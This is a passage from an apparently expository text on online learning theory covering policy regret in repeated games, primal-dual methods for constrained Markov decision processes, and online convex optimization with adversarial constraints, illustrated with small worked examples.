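If a learner always defects, its opponent defects from round two on. Defection is the best reply to those moves, so the learner has zero ordinary regret, although it loses twice as much as it needs to. A learner who always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 0.2 per round, because it would have lost less by defecting if the opponent had kept cooperating regardless, which the opponent in this game would not do. An algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret must therefore end up defecting in most rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and the cooperating learner shows that this implication fails for some opponents.

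Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, so Arora and colleagues' method of holding each action for a block of rounds works here. Over a block of ten rounds, the total loss is 4 or 4.6 for cooperation and 7.4 or 8 for defection, depending on the previous block. A learner who compares whole blocks learns that cooperation is better.

If the adversary has a long memory, sublinear policy regret requires other restrictions on its behavior. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) considers an MDP in which the adversary gains what the learner loses and itself follows an algorithm with low ordinary regret. The per-state method then has sublinear policy regret, by the minimax theorem. The learner's low regret keeps its average loss at most slightly above the value of the game. If the learner had played any fixed policy instead,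 the adversary's low regret would have pushed the average loss up to at least roughly the same value, so no fixed policy could have done much better. The argument requires the players' interests to be strictly opposed, so it does not cover tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain from cooperating.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) measures regret against a strategy that responds to the history of play and may change slowly over time, whereas Arora and colleagues use fixed actions as comparators. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have sublinear regret by this measure. The paper proves that sublinear regret is impossible in general if the comparator can change quickly, or if either the comparator or the opponents have perfect memory.

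Limiting memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough, because players can store information in their own actions. A player who defects whenever anyone defected in the previous round needs only one round of memory, but keeps defecting forever after a single defection. Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of the past to fade. If two histories agree on the last $n$ rounds, the probability of any next action may differ between them by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{n+1})$, for some constant $\gamma$ below 1.

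With $n=0$, this condition rules out strict tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others. Liu and colleagues' projected gradient method, which controls a weaker form of regret based on one-round deviations, requires $\gamma \le 1/8$ in a two-player game. An opponent with two actions can then barely react to past play. It may cooperate with a probability of 53 percent after one history and 47 percent after another, but the difference cannot be much larger.

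Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions, as long as the opponents change their strategies slowly and always leave some probability on every action. As in the robot example, the probability of a history is a product of action probabilities, so the loss isn't convex in them. Liu and colleagues use the same solution, treating the last $M$ rounds of play as the state of a Markov game and optimizing over occupancy measures. With two players and two actions each, remembering five rounds takes 1,024 states. The occupancy measures depend on the opponents' strategies, which the learner sees only after choosing, so its choice has to satisfy constraints that change from round to round. Bringing the average regret below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\Delta/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the opponents' and the comparator's strategies. If $\Delta$ stays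 the same, halving the average regret takes sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times for online gradient descent in the basic game.

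## Learning the penalty for a constraint by online gradient descent

A decision process with a cost budget can be treated as a game between two players. One chooses the policy, and the other sets the multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost over the budget, to keep the first player within the budget. With one constraint, the multiplier is a single number and the payoff is linear in it, so the second player can use online gradient descent even when the policy class is very large.

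### The policy and the price

Let $r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy over an episode, $d(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $\alpha$ the budget. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\, r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\pi) \le \alpha,$$

and $r^*$ is the highest reward that a policy can earn within the budget. The Lagrangian subtracts a charge for any excess:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = r(\pi) - \lambda\big(d(\pi) - \alpha\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

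The policy player maximizes $L$, and the multiplier player minimizes it.

Suppose the policy player commits first. If its policy exceeds the budget, the other player can raise the penalty without limit. If the policy respects the budget, the other player can do no better than a penalty of 0, which leaves $r(\pi)$. The best the policy player can achieve is therefore $r^*$.

If the price comes first, the policy player faces an ordinary MDP in which each step pays its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. This order is more useful in practice, because any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on such a problem. The resulting value is the dual function,

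$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

$D$ is never below $r^*$, since the best policy within the budget is still available and incurs no net penalty. By strong duality, $D$ equals $r^*$ at the right penalty weight, so its minimum is $r^*$.

The robot from earlier takes 3 minutes by the stairs, with 0.1 falls on average, or 5 minutes by the ramp, with none. Its budget is 0.05 falls per crossing. A penalty of $\lambda$ minutes per fall, measured relative to this budget, changes the times to $3 + 0.05\lambda$ for the stairs and $5 - 0.05\lambda$ for the ramp, which is under budget. Both equal 4 minutes at $\lambda = 20$. Choosing the route by a fair coin toss, the best policy within the budget, also takes 4 minutes on average, so strong duality holds.

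### Why strong duality holds

Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of a finite MDP form a polytope. A finite CMDP is therefore a linear program, which Efroni and colleagues write out in full. Every linear program with an optimal solution has a dual with the same optimal value.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for continuous states and actions too. They study the best achievable reward $v(\alpha)$ as a function of the budget $\alpha$. Suppose that $\pi_1$ is the best policy for budget $\alpha_1$ and $\pi_2$ is the best for $\alpha_2$. The average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. This policy stays within the average of the two budgets, so $v$ at that midpoint is at least the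 average of $v(\alpha_1)$ and $v(\alpha_2)$. The same holds for any other weighting, so $v$ is concave.

A concave curve lies below its tangents. If $\lambda^*$ is the slope of a tangent at the actual budget, every policy satisfies

$$r(\pi) \le r^* + \lambda^*\big(d(\pi) - \alpha\big).$$

Exceeding the budget by one unit can raise the reward by at most $\lambda^*$. Rearranging the inequality gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le r^*$ for every policy $\pi$, which is strong duality. The robot's best time decreases from 5 minutes to 3 as the budget rises from 0 to 0.1 falls, a slope of 20 minutes per fall. For larger budgets, the best time stays at 3 minutes and $\lambda^* = 0$.

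This argument fails if the players can't average occupancy measures. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two agents who share a reward but randomize independently. Each agent picks action 1 or 2. The reward is 3 if both pick 1, 4 if both pick 2 and 2 otherwise. The cost is 1 if both pick 2 and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 0.5. The best independent policies earn about 3.09, but the dual value is 3.5. Agents who shared a fair coin toss could play (1,1) or (2,2) with equal probability and earn 3.5 within the budget. With the optimal penalty of 1 per unit of cost, (2,2) is a best response even though its cost is twice the budget.

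Uncertainty about the transitions can also create a duality gap. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, a policy must do well under the worst transition probabilities in a given range. The worst case may differ between policies, so the policies no longer share one polytope. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive when a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval, and vanishes when the interval shrinks to a point.

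Even where strong duality holds, the optimal penalty doesn't determine the optimal policy. At a penalty of 20 minutes per fall, the stairs, the ramp and every mixture of the two are equally good for the robot. Below 20 it always takes the stairs, and above 20 it always takes the ramp, so no fixed penalty can ensure that it chooses each with probability 1/2. The equivalence that Paternain and colleagues describe between the constrained problem and its dual applies to their optimal values, and a best response to the optimal penalty may still break the constraint.

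They also show that restricting the policy to a parametrized class, such as a neural network, creates a gap at most proportional to the class's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. In their grid-world experiment, an agent can reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. The gap practically vanished with exact best responses and shrank more slowly with one policy-gradient step per penalty update. Merging neighbouring states, which makes the policy class coarser, widened the gap, and with the coarsest merging the agent didn't learn a successful policy.

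### Slater's condition and the size of the price

Online gradient descent needs a bounded set, but prices can be arbitrarily high. Slater's condition provides a limit. It requires some policy $\bar\pi$ to satisfy the constraint with room to spare, so that $d(\bar\pi) \le \alpha - \xi$ for a margin $\xi > 0$. Applying the tangent inequality to $\bar\pi$ gives $r(\bar\pi) \le r^* - \lambda^*\xi$, and therefore

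$$\lambda^* \le \frac{r^* - r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

For the robot, the ramp has a margin of 0.05 falls and takes one minute longer than the best policy within the budget, so $\lambda^* \le 1/0.05 = 20$. This bound is exact. The robot may not know $r^*$ in advance, but it can use the best reward achievable without the constraint instead. The stairs are 2 minutes faster than the ramp, so the bound becomes $2/0.05 = 40$.

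In a finite CMDP, strong duality holds even without Slater's condition, but the optimal penalties may then have no upper limit. If the robot's budget were zero falls, any penalty of 20 or more would be optimal. With continuous actions, there may be no optimal penalty. Suppose a vehicle chooses a speed $a$ between 0 and 1, earns reward $a$ and incurs cost $a^2$. Then $v(\alpha) = \sqrt{\alpha}$, which has infinite slope at a budget of zero, so the vehicle gains by moving a little at any finite penalty.

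Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, call Slater's condition mild because designers usually know some policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. But halving that margin doubles the limit on the penalty, and the regret bound for online gradient descent grows in proportion to that limit.

### Two comparators, two guarantees

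Choose a cap $\Lambda$ greater than $\lambda^*$. Each round then has three steps:

1. The multiplier player announces a price $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $\Lambda$.
2. The policy player chooses a policy $\pi_t$ that maximizes $L(\pi,\lambda_t)$.
3. The multiplier player sees the excess $g_t = d(\pi_t) - \alpha$ and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \Pi_{[0,\Lambda]}\big(\lambda_t + \eta\, g_t\big).$$

This is online gradient descent on the losses $L(\pi_t,\lambda)$, whose slope in $\lambda$ is $-g_t$. The price rises after a round over budget and falls after a round under it. If $R$ bounds the multiplier's regret, then for every fixed price $\lambda$ in $[0,\Lambda]$,

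$$\sum_{t=1}^T (\lambda - \lambda_t)\, g_t \le R.$$

The regret bound holds even though $\pi_t$ depends on $\lambda_t$.

Now consider the policy player. It could have played the best policy within the budget, for which $L$ is at least $r^*$ at any price. Its best response does at least as well, so $r(\pi_t) - \lambda_t g_t \ge r^*$, or

$$r^* - r(\pi_t) \le -\lambda_t\, g_t.$$

Sum this over all rounds, add $\lambda\sum_t g_t$ to both sides, and apply the regret bound:

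$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(r^* - r(\pi_t)\big) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^T g_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T(\lambda - \lambda_t)\,g_t \;\le\; R.$$

The inequality holds for every $\lambda$ in $[0,\Lambda]$, and its two endpoints give the two guarantees.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the second sum, so the average reward falls short of $r^*$ by at most

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(r^* - r(\pi_t)\big) \le \frac{R}{T}.$$

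Setting $\lambda = \Lambda$ puts the largest available weight on the violation. The shortfall in reward can be negative, since policies over budget may earn more than $r^*$, and a large negative shortfall could hide a large violation. The tangent inequality rules this out. It gives $r^* - r(\pi_t) \ge -\lambda^* g_t$, so the first sum is at least $-\lambda^*\sum_t g_t$. Hence $(\Lambda - \lambda^*)\sum_t g_t \le R$, and

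$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_t \le \frac{R}{T(\Lambda - \lambda^*)}.$$

The left side is the average signed violation. If $|g_t| \le G$, the constant step size $\eta = \Lambda/(G\sqrt T)$ gives $R = \Lambda G\sqrt T$, so both averages shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt T$.

For the robot with $\Lambda = 40$, $G$ is 0.05 and $R$ is 200 after 10,000 crossings. Its average time is at most 0.02 minutes longer than the best possible within the budget, and it exceeds the budget by at most 0.001 falls per crossing. These figures assume that the robot updates the penalty using the expected number of falls. If it uses the actual number instead, the bounds hold only on average over the noise, and both they and $G$ become 19 times larger because a single fall exceeds the budget by 0.95.

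### A game with two actions

Suppose each episode consists of one choice. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.5. The best policy within the budget chooses each with probability one half, so $r^* = 0.5$. With penalty $\lambda$, "fast" is worth $1 - 0.5\lambda$ and "slow" is worth $0.5\lambda$. These are equal at $\lambda = 1$, so $\lambda^* = 1$.

Let $\Lambda = 2$ and $T = 10{,}000$, and suppose every round is over or under budget by 0.5. Then $G = 0.5$, $\eta = 2/(0.5 \times 100) = 0.04$ and $R = 100$. By the theorem, the average shortfall in reward is at most 0.01, and because $\Lambda - \lambda^* = 1$, the average violation is also at most 0.01.

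Suppose the penalty starts at 0 and the policy player chooses "fast" when it is indifferent. Each "fast" round raises the penalty by 0.02 and each "slow" round lowers it by 0.02. Over the first 51 rounds, the penalty climbs from 0 to 1.00 and the player always chooses "fast". In round 52 the penalty is 1.02, so the player chooses "slow", which brings the penalty back to 1.00. The player then alternates between "fast" and "slow". In total it plays "fast" 5,025 times and "slow" 4,975 times, so the average cost is 0.5025 and the average violation is 0.0025, a quarter of the bound. The average reward is also 0.5025, slightly more than $r^*$, because the learner exceeded the cost limit.

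As long as the penalty stays strictly between its limits, it changes by exactly $\eta g_t$ in each round, so the total violation is $(\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1)/\eta$. Here that is $1/0.04 = 25$. All of this violation comes from the penalty's initial climb, and a learner that started with a penalty of 1 would have had none.

If the penalty reaches its cap $\Lambda$, it no longer tracks the total constraint violation. The table shows the results for other caps, each with step size $\Lambda/(G\sqrt T)$.

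| Cap $\Lambda$ | Bound on average reward shortfall | Bound on average violation | Actual average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | none | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 |

With a cap of 1, the penalty stops at the point of indifference and the learner plays "fast" forever, earning twice $r^*$ at twice the allowed cost. Raising the cap well above $\lambda^*$ hardly improves the bound on the violation, which never falls below $G/\sqrt T = 0.005$, and steadily worsens the bound on the reward. A cap of about twice $\lambda^*$ is therefore a reasonable compromise.

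The learner can also cancel the remaining violation by aiming for a stricter budget. In this game, a working budget of 0.489 with the same step and cap guarantees an average cost below 0.5, but lowers the best achievable reward by 0.011. Ding and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, with average violation at most zero and a reduction in reward that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

All these figures describe the mixture policy, which picks one of the 10,000 rounds at random and plays that round's policy. Half of the individual rounds exceed the budget by 0.5. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees for such methods usually hold only for the mixture policy, which requires storing every intermediate policy. If the transitions are known, averaging the occupancy measures gives a single randomized policy with the same expected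 reward and cost as the mixture.

### Natural policy gradient instead of a best response

Solving an MDP exactly in every round takes a lot of computation, so a policy player can instead improve its current policy a little each round. Let $R_\pi$ be its regret against the best policy within the budget, measured by the Lagrangian at the announced multipliers. The derivation still holds with $R + R_\pi$ in place of $R$, so it remains to bound $R_\pi$.

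Ding and colleagues, who introduced their method in 2020, use the natural policy gradient. They consider discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, and per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1. Total reward is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With one parameter for each state and action, the natural gradient removes the factor that left the robot stuck on the ramp, the probability of reaching the state. The update becomes multiplicative weights in each state:

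$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}A_t(s,a)\right).$$

Here $A_t(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, which measures how much better it is than the policy's average in state $s$ when costs are weighted by the current penalty. The update has the same form as in the method for adversarial MDPs that uses one learner per state, but the penalty takes the place of the adversary.

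A price that changes slowly is much easier to handle than arbitrary losses. Ding and colleagues prove that each policy update improves the Lagrangian, or leaves it unchanged, at the current price. The policy can lose ground only when the price moves. With $A$ actions and a price step of $\eta_2$, they obtain

$$\frac{R_\pi}{T} \le \frac{\ln A}{\eta_1 T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T} + \frac{2\eta_2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

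The policy step $\eta_1 = 2\ln A$ can stay constant as $T$ grows, but in an adversarial MDP it would have to shrink. The multiplier step $\eta_2 = 2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$ shrinks with $T$, and the last term becomes $4/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$. The multiplier's regret adds only $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$ to the reward bound. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy's contribution is about 40 times as large.

Ding and colleagues cap the price at $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, which is at least twice $\lambda^*$, and use the same two comparators. The final bounds are

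$$\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T} \ \text{ for the reward shortfall and } \ \frac{2/\xi + 4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T} \ \text{ for the violation.}$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, a margin of $\xi = 1$ and 10,000 iterations, the bounds are 7 and 6, even though no policy can earn more than 10. After a million iterations they are 0.7 and 0.6. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward bound is trivial for the first 490,000 iterations.

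Ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities have a much weaker guarantee. Ding and colleagues prove a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ for them, with a constant that grows with the number of states and actions. Their theorem also requires a starting policy that earns at least $r^*$.

The faster rate assumes exact gradients, and halving the target error then takes four times as many iterations. When the learner estimates the gradients from sampled trajectories, halving the error takes about 16 times as many trajectories.

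### Optimistic planning with unknown transitions

A learner that doesn't know the transitions can't compute a best response. In the method of Efroni and colleagues, the learner keeps a confidence set of transition probabilities compatible with past episodes. In every episode, it chooses the policy and the transition probabilities from this set that together look best under the current multiplier, using the lowest plausible values for the costs. The multiplier player then applies online gradient descent to the excess predicted by this optimistic model.

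Since the true model is in the confidence set with high probability, the optimistic value of the Lagrangian is still at least $r^*$, and the earlier argument works for the predicted rewards and costs. The actual ones can be worse. Let $E_r$ and $E_d$ be the total amounts by which the predictions overstate reward and understate cost. Then the total shortfall in reward is at most $R + E_r$, and the total violation is at most

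$$\frac{R + E_r + \Lambda E_d}{\Lambda - \lambda^*}.$$

Both per-episode errors shrink as the learner collects data, because when an optimistic policy performs worse than predicted, it also visits the states where the model was wrong.

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, there are $S$ states, and each action leads to at most $N'$ different next states. Up to constants and logarithms, Efroni and colleagues bound the reward regret with one constraint by

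$$\sqrt{SN'H^4T} + \rho H\sqrt T,$$

where $\rho$ is the limit on $\lambda^*$ from Slater's condition. The first term is the cost of learning the model, and the second is the multiplier's regret. For 10 steps, 100 states, $N' = 100$ and $\rho = 1$, they are $10{,}000\sqrt T$ and $10\sqrt T$. Learning the price therefore adds almost nothing to the bound, but the cost of learning the model makes it trivial for roughly the first million episodes. The bound on the signed violation is of order $(1 + 1/\rho)\sqrt{SN'H^4T}$, again mostly because of the model.

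A variant that takes less computation has the policy player make one multiplicative-weights update per episode instead of computing a new plan. This adds about $H^2(1+\rho)\sqrt T$ to the reward regret, or $200\sqrt T$ in the same case. The variant caps the penalty at $\rho$, which may be too low. In the game with two actions, $\rho = \lambda^* = 1$, and the two-comparator argument doesn't bound the violation at that cap. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem with their factor of two.

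Efroni and colleagues also study algorithms that don't learn a penalty and instead solve an optimistic version of the whole linear program in each episode. Their guarantee is stronger because it bounds the total amount by which episodes exceed the constraint's limit, without letting episodes below the limit offset those above it. The linear program in the first algorithm has on the order of $S^2HA$ variables, or a million with 10 actions in the example above. A simpler version has about 10,000 variables but a larger constant term in its regret bound.

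An optimistic algorithm has to take the constraint into account. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, show this with a two-state example. Each step in the second state has reward 1 and cost 1, and the first state has neither. One action in the first state leads to the second with an unknown probability, say 0.75. Otherwise, each state is equally likely to come next. A standard optimistic algorithm learns that this action earns more and ends up always choosing it. It then spends 60 percent of its time in the second state, so it exceeds a budget of 0.55 per step indefinitely.

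Singh and colleagues solve a linear program to find a policy that respects the budget within the optimistic model. They study a process that never restarts, and prove that the expected reward regret and the expected signed violation are both of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million steps, compared with 1,000 for a $\sqrt T$ rate. Their method also lets the user reduce the violation of particular constraints by accepting less reward and larger violations of the other constraints.

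### Learning from recorded data

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) applies the same game when the learner can't interact with the environment and has only a fixed set of recorded transitions, perhaps from policies that broke the constraints. In each round, the policy player uses the data to find a policy for the current penalty. A second procedure estimates that policy's reward and constraint values, and the multiplier player updates the penalty using the estimated excess of those values over their limits.

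The procedure returns a mixture of all the policies so far. It stops once the estimated duality gap of the average policy and average penalty is below a chosen threshold, so it can stop early if the players converge faster than the regret bound guarantees.

Le and colleagues allow any low-regret algorithm, including online gradient descent, to learn the penalty. With many constraints they prefer exponentiated gradient, a form of multiplicative weights. For $m$ constraints, its regret grows like $\sqrt{T\ln m}$ instead of gradient descent's $\sqrt{mT}$. With 100 constraints, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ is about 2 instead of 10, but with only a few constraints the improvement is small.

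They cap the sum of the multipliers at a constant $B$ and remark that an exact solution would require $B$ to be infinite. The derivation above suggests that a finite $B$ is enough. If $B$ exceeds $\lambda^*$ (or the sum of the optimal multipliers, if there are several constraints), and the policy player's responses and the cost estimates are exact, then the average violation goes to zero as the regret per round does.

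Estimation is the harder problem because a fixed dataset may contain little about the situations that a new policy reaches, whereas an online method observes the current policy's actual costs in new episodes. In the game with two actions, errors of up to 0.01 in every estimated reward and cost can add 0.06 to the bound on the average violation, and playing more rounds doesn't reduce this. Le and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated racing car that had to drive smoothly and stay near the centre of its lane. They derive separate error bounds for the cost estimates, because regret bounds for the multiplier apply only to the costs that the multiplier player receives.

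## Constraints that an adversary changes

The multiplier's guarantees in the last section require a constraint that stays the same in every round. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009) that if an adversary can change the constraint as well as the losses, no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation. Regret here is measured against the best fixed choice that meets the constraint on average.

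### A proof in two phases

A game with two actions, "fast" and "slow", is enough to prove this. "Slow" earns no reward and always uses exactly its budget. The adversary picks one of two versions of the game, which differ only in the second half.

| | Reward of "fast" | Cost of "fast" minus budget |
|---|---|---|
| First half, both versions | 1 | 1 |
| Second half, version A | 0 | −1 |
| Second half, version B | 0 | 1 |

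In version A, always playing "fast" builds up a constraint violation of $T/2$ and then cancels all of it, so it meets the constraint on average and earns $T/2$. In version B, playing "fast" with any fixed probability above zero breaks the constraint, so the comparator always plays "slow" and earns nothing.

Let $N$ be the expected number of times the learner plays "fast" in the first half. $N is the same in both versions because the learner can't yet tell them apart. The learner's regret in version A is $T/2 - N$. Its violation in version B is at least $N$, because no action in the second half can reduce the total. The regret and violation sum to at least $T/2$, so one of them is at least $T/4$, or 2,500 in a game of 10,000 rounds. This holds even if the learner knows the table in advance, and even though signed violation would let rounds below the limit offset rounds above it.

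Mannor and colleagues also determine how much reward a learner can guarantee. They write the comparator's reward as a function of how often each kind of round occurs. A learner can attain the largest convex function that lies below that function, and with a single constraint it can't guarantee more. In the two-phase game, the comparator earns nothing if all rounds are of the same kind. A convex function that is zero in those cases can't be positive for any mixture of them, so the learner can guarantee no more than "slow" earns.

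The problem can be hard even when costs are fixed. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, recount an example by Immorlica and colleagues in which an action always costs 1 and the budget is $T/2$. The action earns $1/2$ per round in the first half, then either 1 or 0 per round in the second. Play stops when the budget runs out, so a comparator may spend it all early.

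If the reward is 1 per round in the second half, the best fixed strategy plays the action half the time and earns $3T/8$. Otherwise, the best strategy uses the whole budget in the first half and earns $T/4$. A learner who uses $s$ of the budget in the first half has regret of at least $s/2 - T/8$ in the first case and $T/4 - s/2$ in the second. These bounds sum to $T/8$, so the regret in one of the cases is at least $T/16$, which is 625 after 10,000 rounds.

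### Comparators that are feasible in every round

One way around the impossibility is to weaken the comparator. Let $g_t(x)$ be the cost of $x$ in round $t$ minus the budget, and suppose that $g_t$ and the loss $f_t$ are convex and that the learner sees them only after choosing. We require comparators to satisfy $g_t(x) \le 0$ in every round, rather than just $\sum_t g_t(x) \le 0$, and assume that at least one such comparator exists.

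In the two-phase game only "slow" qualifies, so a learner who always plays "slow" has no regret and no violation. The 5,000 units of reward that it misses in version A no longer count as regret. This benchmark is weaker, but it allows guarantees on positive violation, where staying under the limit in one round doesn't offset exceeding it in another.

Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2012) studied a simpler problem, in which the constraint is fixed. Projecting onto the set it defines can take a lot of computation, so they let the learner violate the constraint to a controlled extent. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025), Mahdavi et al. were the first to obtain both sublinear regret and sublinear violation for fixed constraints with online gradient descent.

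Early methods for changing constraints usually assumed Slater's condition, and their bounds grew without limit as the Slater margin shrank. Guo and colleagues (2022) removed that assumption and obtained regret of order $\sqrt T$ and positive violation of order $T^{3/4}$, but their learner has to solve a constrained convex problem in every round. Sinha and Vaze (2024) reduced the violation to order $\sqrt T\log T$ with a method that needs only a gradient step and a projection onto the original set.

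### The surrogate loss

Sinha and Vaze add a penalty to the loss and run ordinary online gradient descent on the sum. The penalty's weight grows exponentially with the violation so far.

First divide $f_t$ and $g_t$ by $2GD$, where $G$ limits the slopes of both, and replace negative values of $g_t$ by zero. Call the results $\tilde f_t$ and $\tilde g_t$. Let $Q_t$ be the sum of $\tilde g_s(x_s)$ up to and including round $t$, and let $\Phi(Q) = e^{\lambda Q} - 1$. The surrogate loss is

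$$\hat f_t(x) = \tilde f_t(x) + \Phi'(Q_t)\,\tilde g_t(x).$$

Because $\Phi$ is convex, its increase in one round is at most $\Phi'(Q_t)\,\tilde g_t(x_t)$, which is exactly the penalty that the learner pays. A comparator $u$ that is feasible in every round pays no penalty. Therefore

$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) + \tilde f_t(x_t) - \tilde f_t(u) \le \hat f_t(x_t) - \hat f_t(u).$$

Summing over all rounds gives

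$$\Phi(Q_T) + \text{Regret}_T(\tilde f) \le \text{Regret}_T(\hat f).$$

A bound on the surrogate regret therefore controls both quantities on the left. The slopes of $\hat f_t$ have no limit known in advance, so the learner uses the adaptive steps described earlier, whose regret is at most $D\sqrt{2\sum_t \|\nabla \hat f_t(x_t)\|^2}$. Each slope is at most $(1 + \Phi'(Q_t))/(2D)$, and $\Phi'(Q_t)$ is largest in the last round. Since $\Phi' = \lambda(\Phi + 1)$, the right side is at most

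$$\sqrt{T/2}\,\big(1 + \lambda + \lambda\Phi(Q_T)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{2T}$, the last term is half of $\Phi(Q_T)$, and subtracting it from both sides leaves

$$\tfrac12\Phi(Q_T) + \text{Regret}_T(\tilde f) \le \sqrt{T/2} + \tfrac12.$$

Dropping the first term and undoing the scaling shows that the regret is at most $GD(\sqrt{2T} + 1)$. That is only $GD$ more than the bound for the same steps without any constraint.

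For the violation, note that $\tilde f_t$ varies by at most $1/2$ over the set, so the scaled regret can't be below $-T/2$. Hence $e^{\lambda Q_T} \le T + \sqrt{2T} + 2$. Taking logarithms and undoing the scaling again gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \max\{0, g_t(x_t)\} \le 2\sqrt2\,GD\sqrt T\,\ln\!\big(T + \sqrt{2T} + 2\big).$$

Because of the exponential, even a negative regret of order $T$ allows a violation of only about $\sqrt T$ times a logarithm.

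After 10,000 rounds, the bounds are about $142GD$ for regret and $2{,}609GD$ for violation. The violation in any one round is at most $GD$, so the violation bound is about a quarter of the largest possible total.

The method can accumulate a large violation. In the two-phase game, $G = D = 1$, and the penalty's weight starts at only 0.007. It takes about 1,400 rounds of "fast" before a unit of overspending outweighs a unit of reward, and the total violation reaches about 1,500 before the learner has switched to "slow". This initial wait grows like $\sqrt T\ln T$, so the logarithm comes from the method itself, not just from the proof.

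The weight $\lambda$ depends on $T$, so the violation bound at an early round $t$ is of order $\sqrt T\log T$, not $\sqrt t\log t$. Sarkar and Sinha remove this dependence by letting $\lambda_t$ shrink over time. A smaller $\lambda_t$ would reduce the potential $\Phi$ and break the proof, so they also multiply the old total by $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ in every round. This gives regret and positive violation each of order $\sqrt t$, up to logarithms, at every round $t$ and without restarts. But with the constants in their theorem, the violation bound exceeds the trivial bound $GDt$ for roughly the first four million rounds.

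A learner that can predict the next gradients can achieve better bounds. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Lekeufack and Jordan, 2024) combines the surrogate loss with optimistic updates. In its bounds, the total squared prediction error replaces $T$ under the square roots, with separate errors for the losses and the constraints. With useless predictions, the rates are the same as Sinha and Vaze's.

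### Violation below the square root

The surrogate method records how much the learner has violated past constraints, but not where those constraints were. Vaze and Sinha (2025) instead keep the set $S_t$ of all points that satisfy every constraint so far. Their learner takes a gradient step on the latest loss and projects the result onto $S_t$. This requires the whole region that each new constraint allows, while the surrogate method needs only the constraint's value and slope at $x_t$.

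The standard regret proof still applies, because a comparator that is feasible in every round belongs to every $S_t$. The violation in a round is at most $G$ times the distance from $x_t$ to the new set. On an interval, each new constraint permanently removes the segment between $x_t$ and the new set, so these distances sum to at most $D$ and the total violation is at most $GD$. In the two-phase game, a learner who starts with "fast" violates the constraint once.

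*Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) extends the idea to the plane. If the projection moves the learner by $p$, and the old set has width $w$ along the new boundary line, then the set loses an area of at least $pw/2$ and a perimeter of at least $\sqrt{p^2 + w^2/4} - w/2$.

When $w$ is smaller than $p$, the lost perimeter is at least $p/2$, so the total movement in such rounds is at most a constant times $D$. When $w$ is larger, the lost perimeter is at least $p^2/(2w)$. Multiplying this loss by the lost area cancels $w$ and leaves at least $p^3/4$. Since the total area and perimeter are limited, the sum of the movements grows at most like $T^{1/3}$. Positive violation is at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$, about $86GD$ after 10,000 rounds, and the regret remains of order $\sqrt T$.

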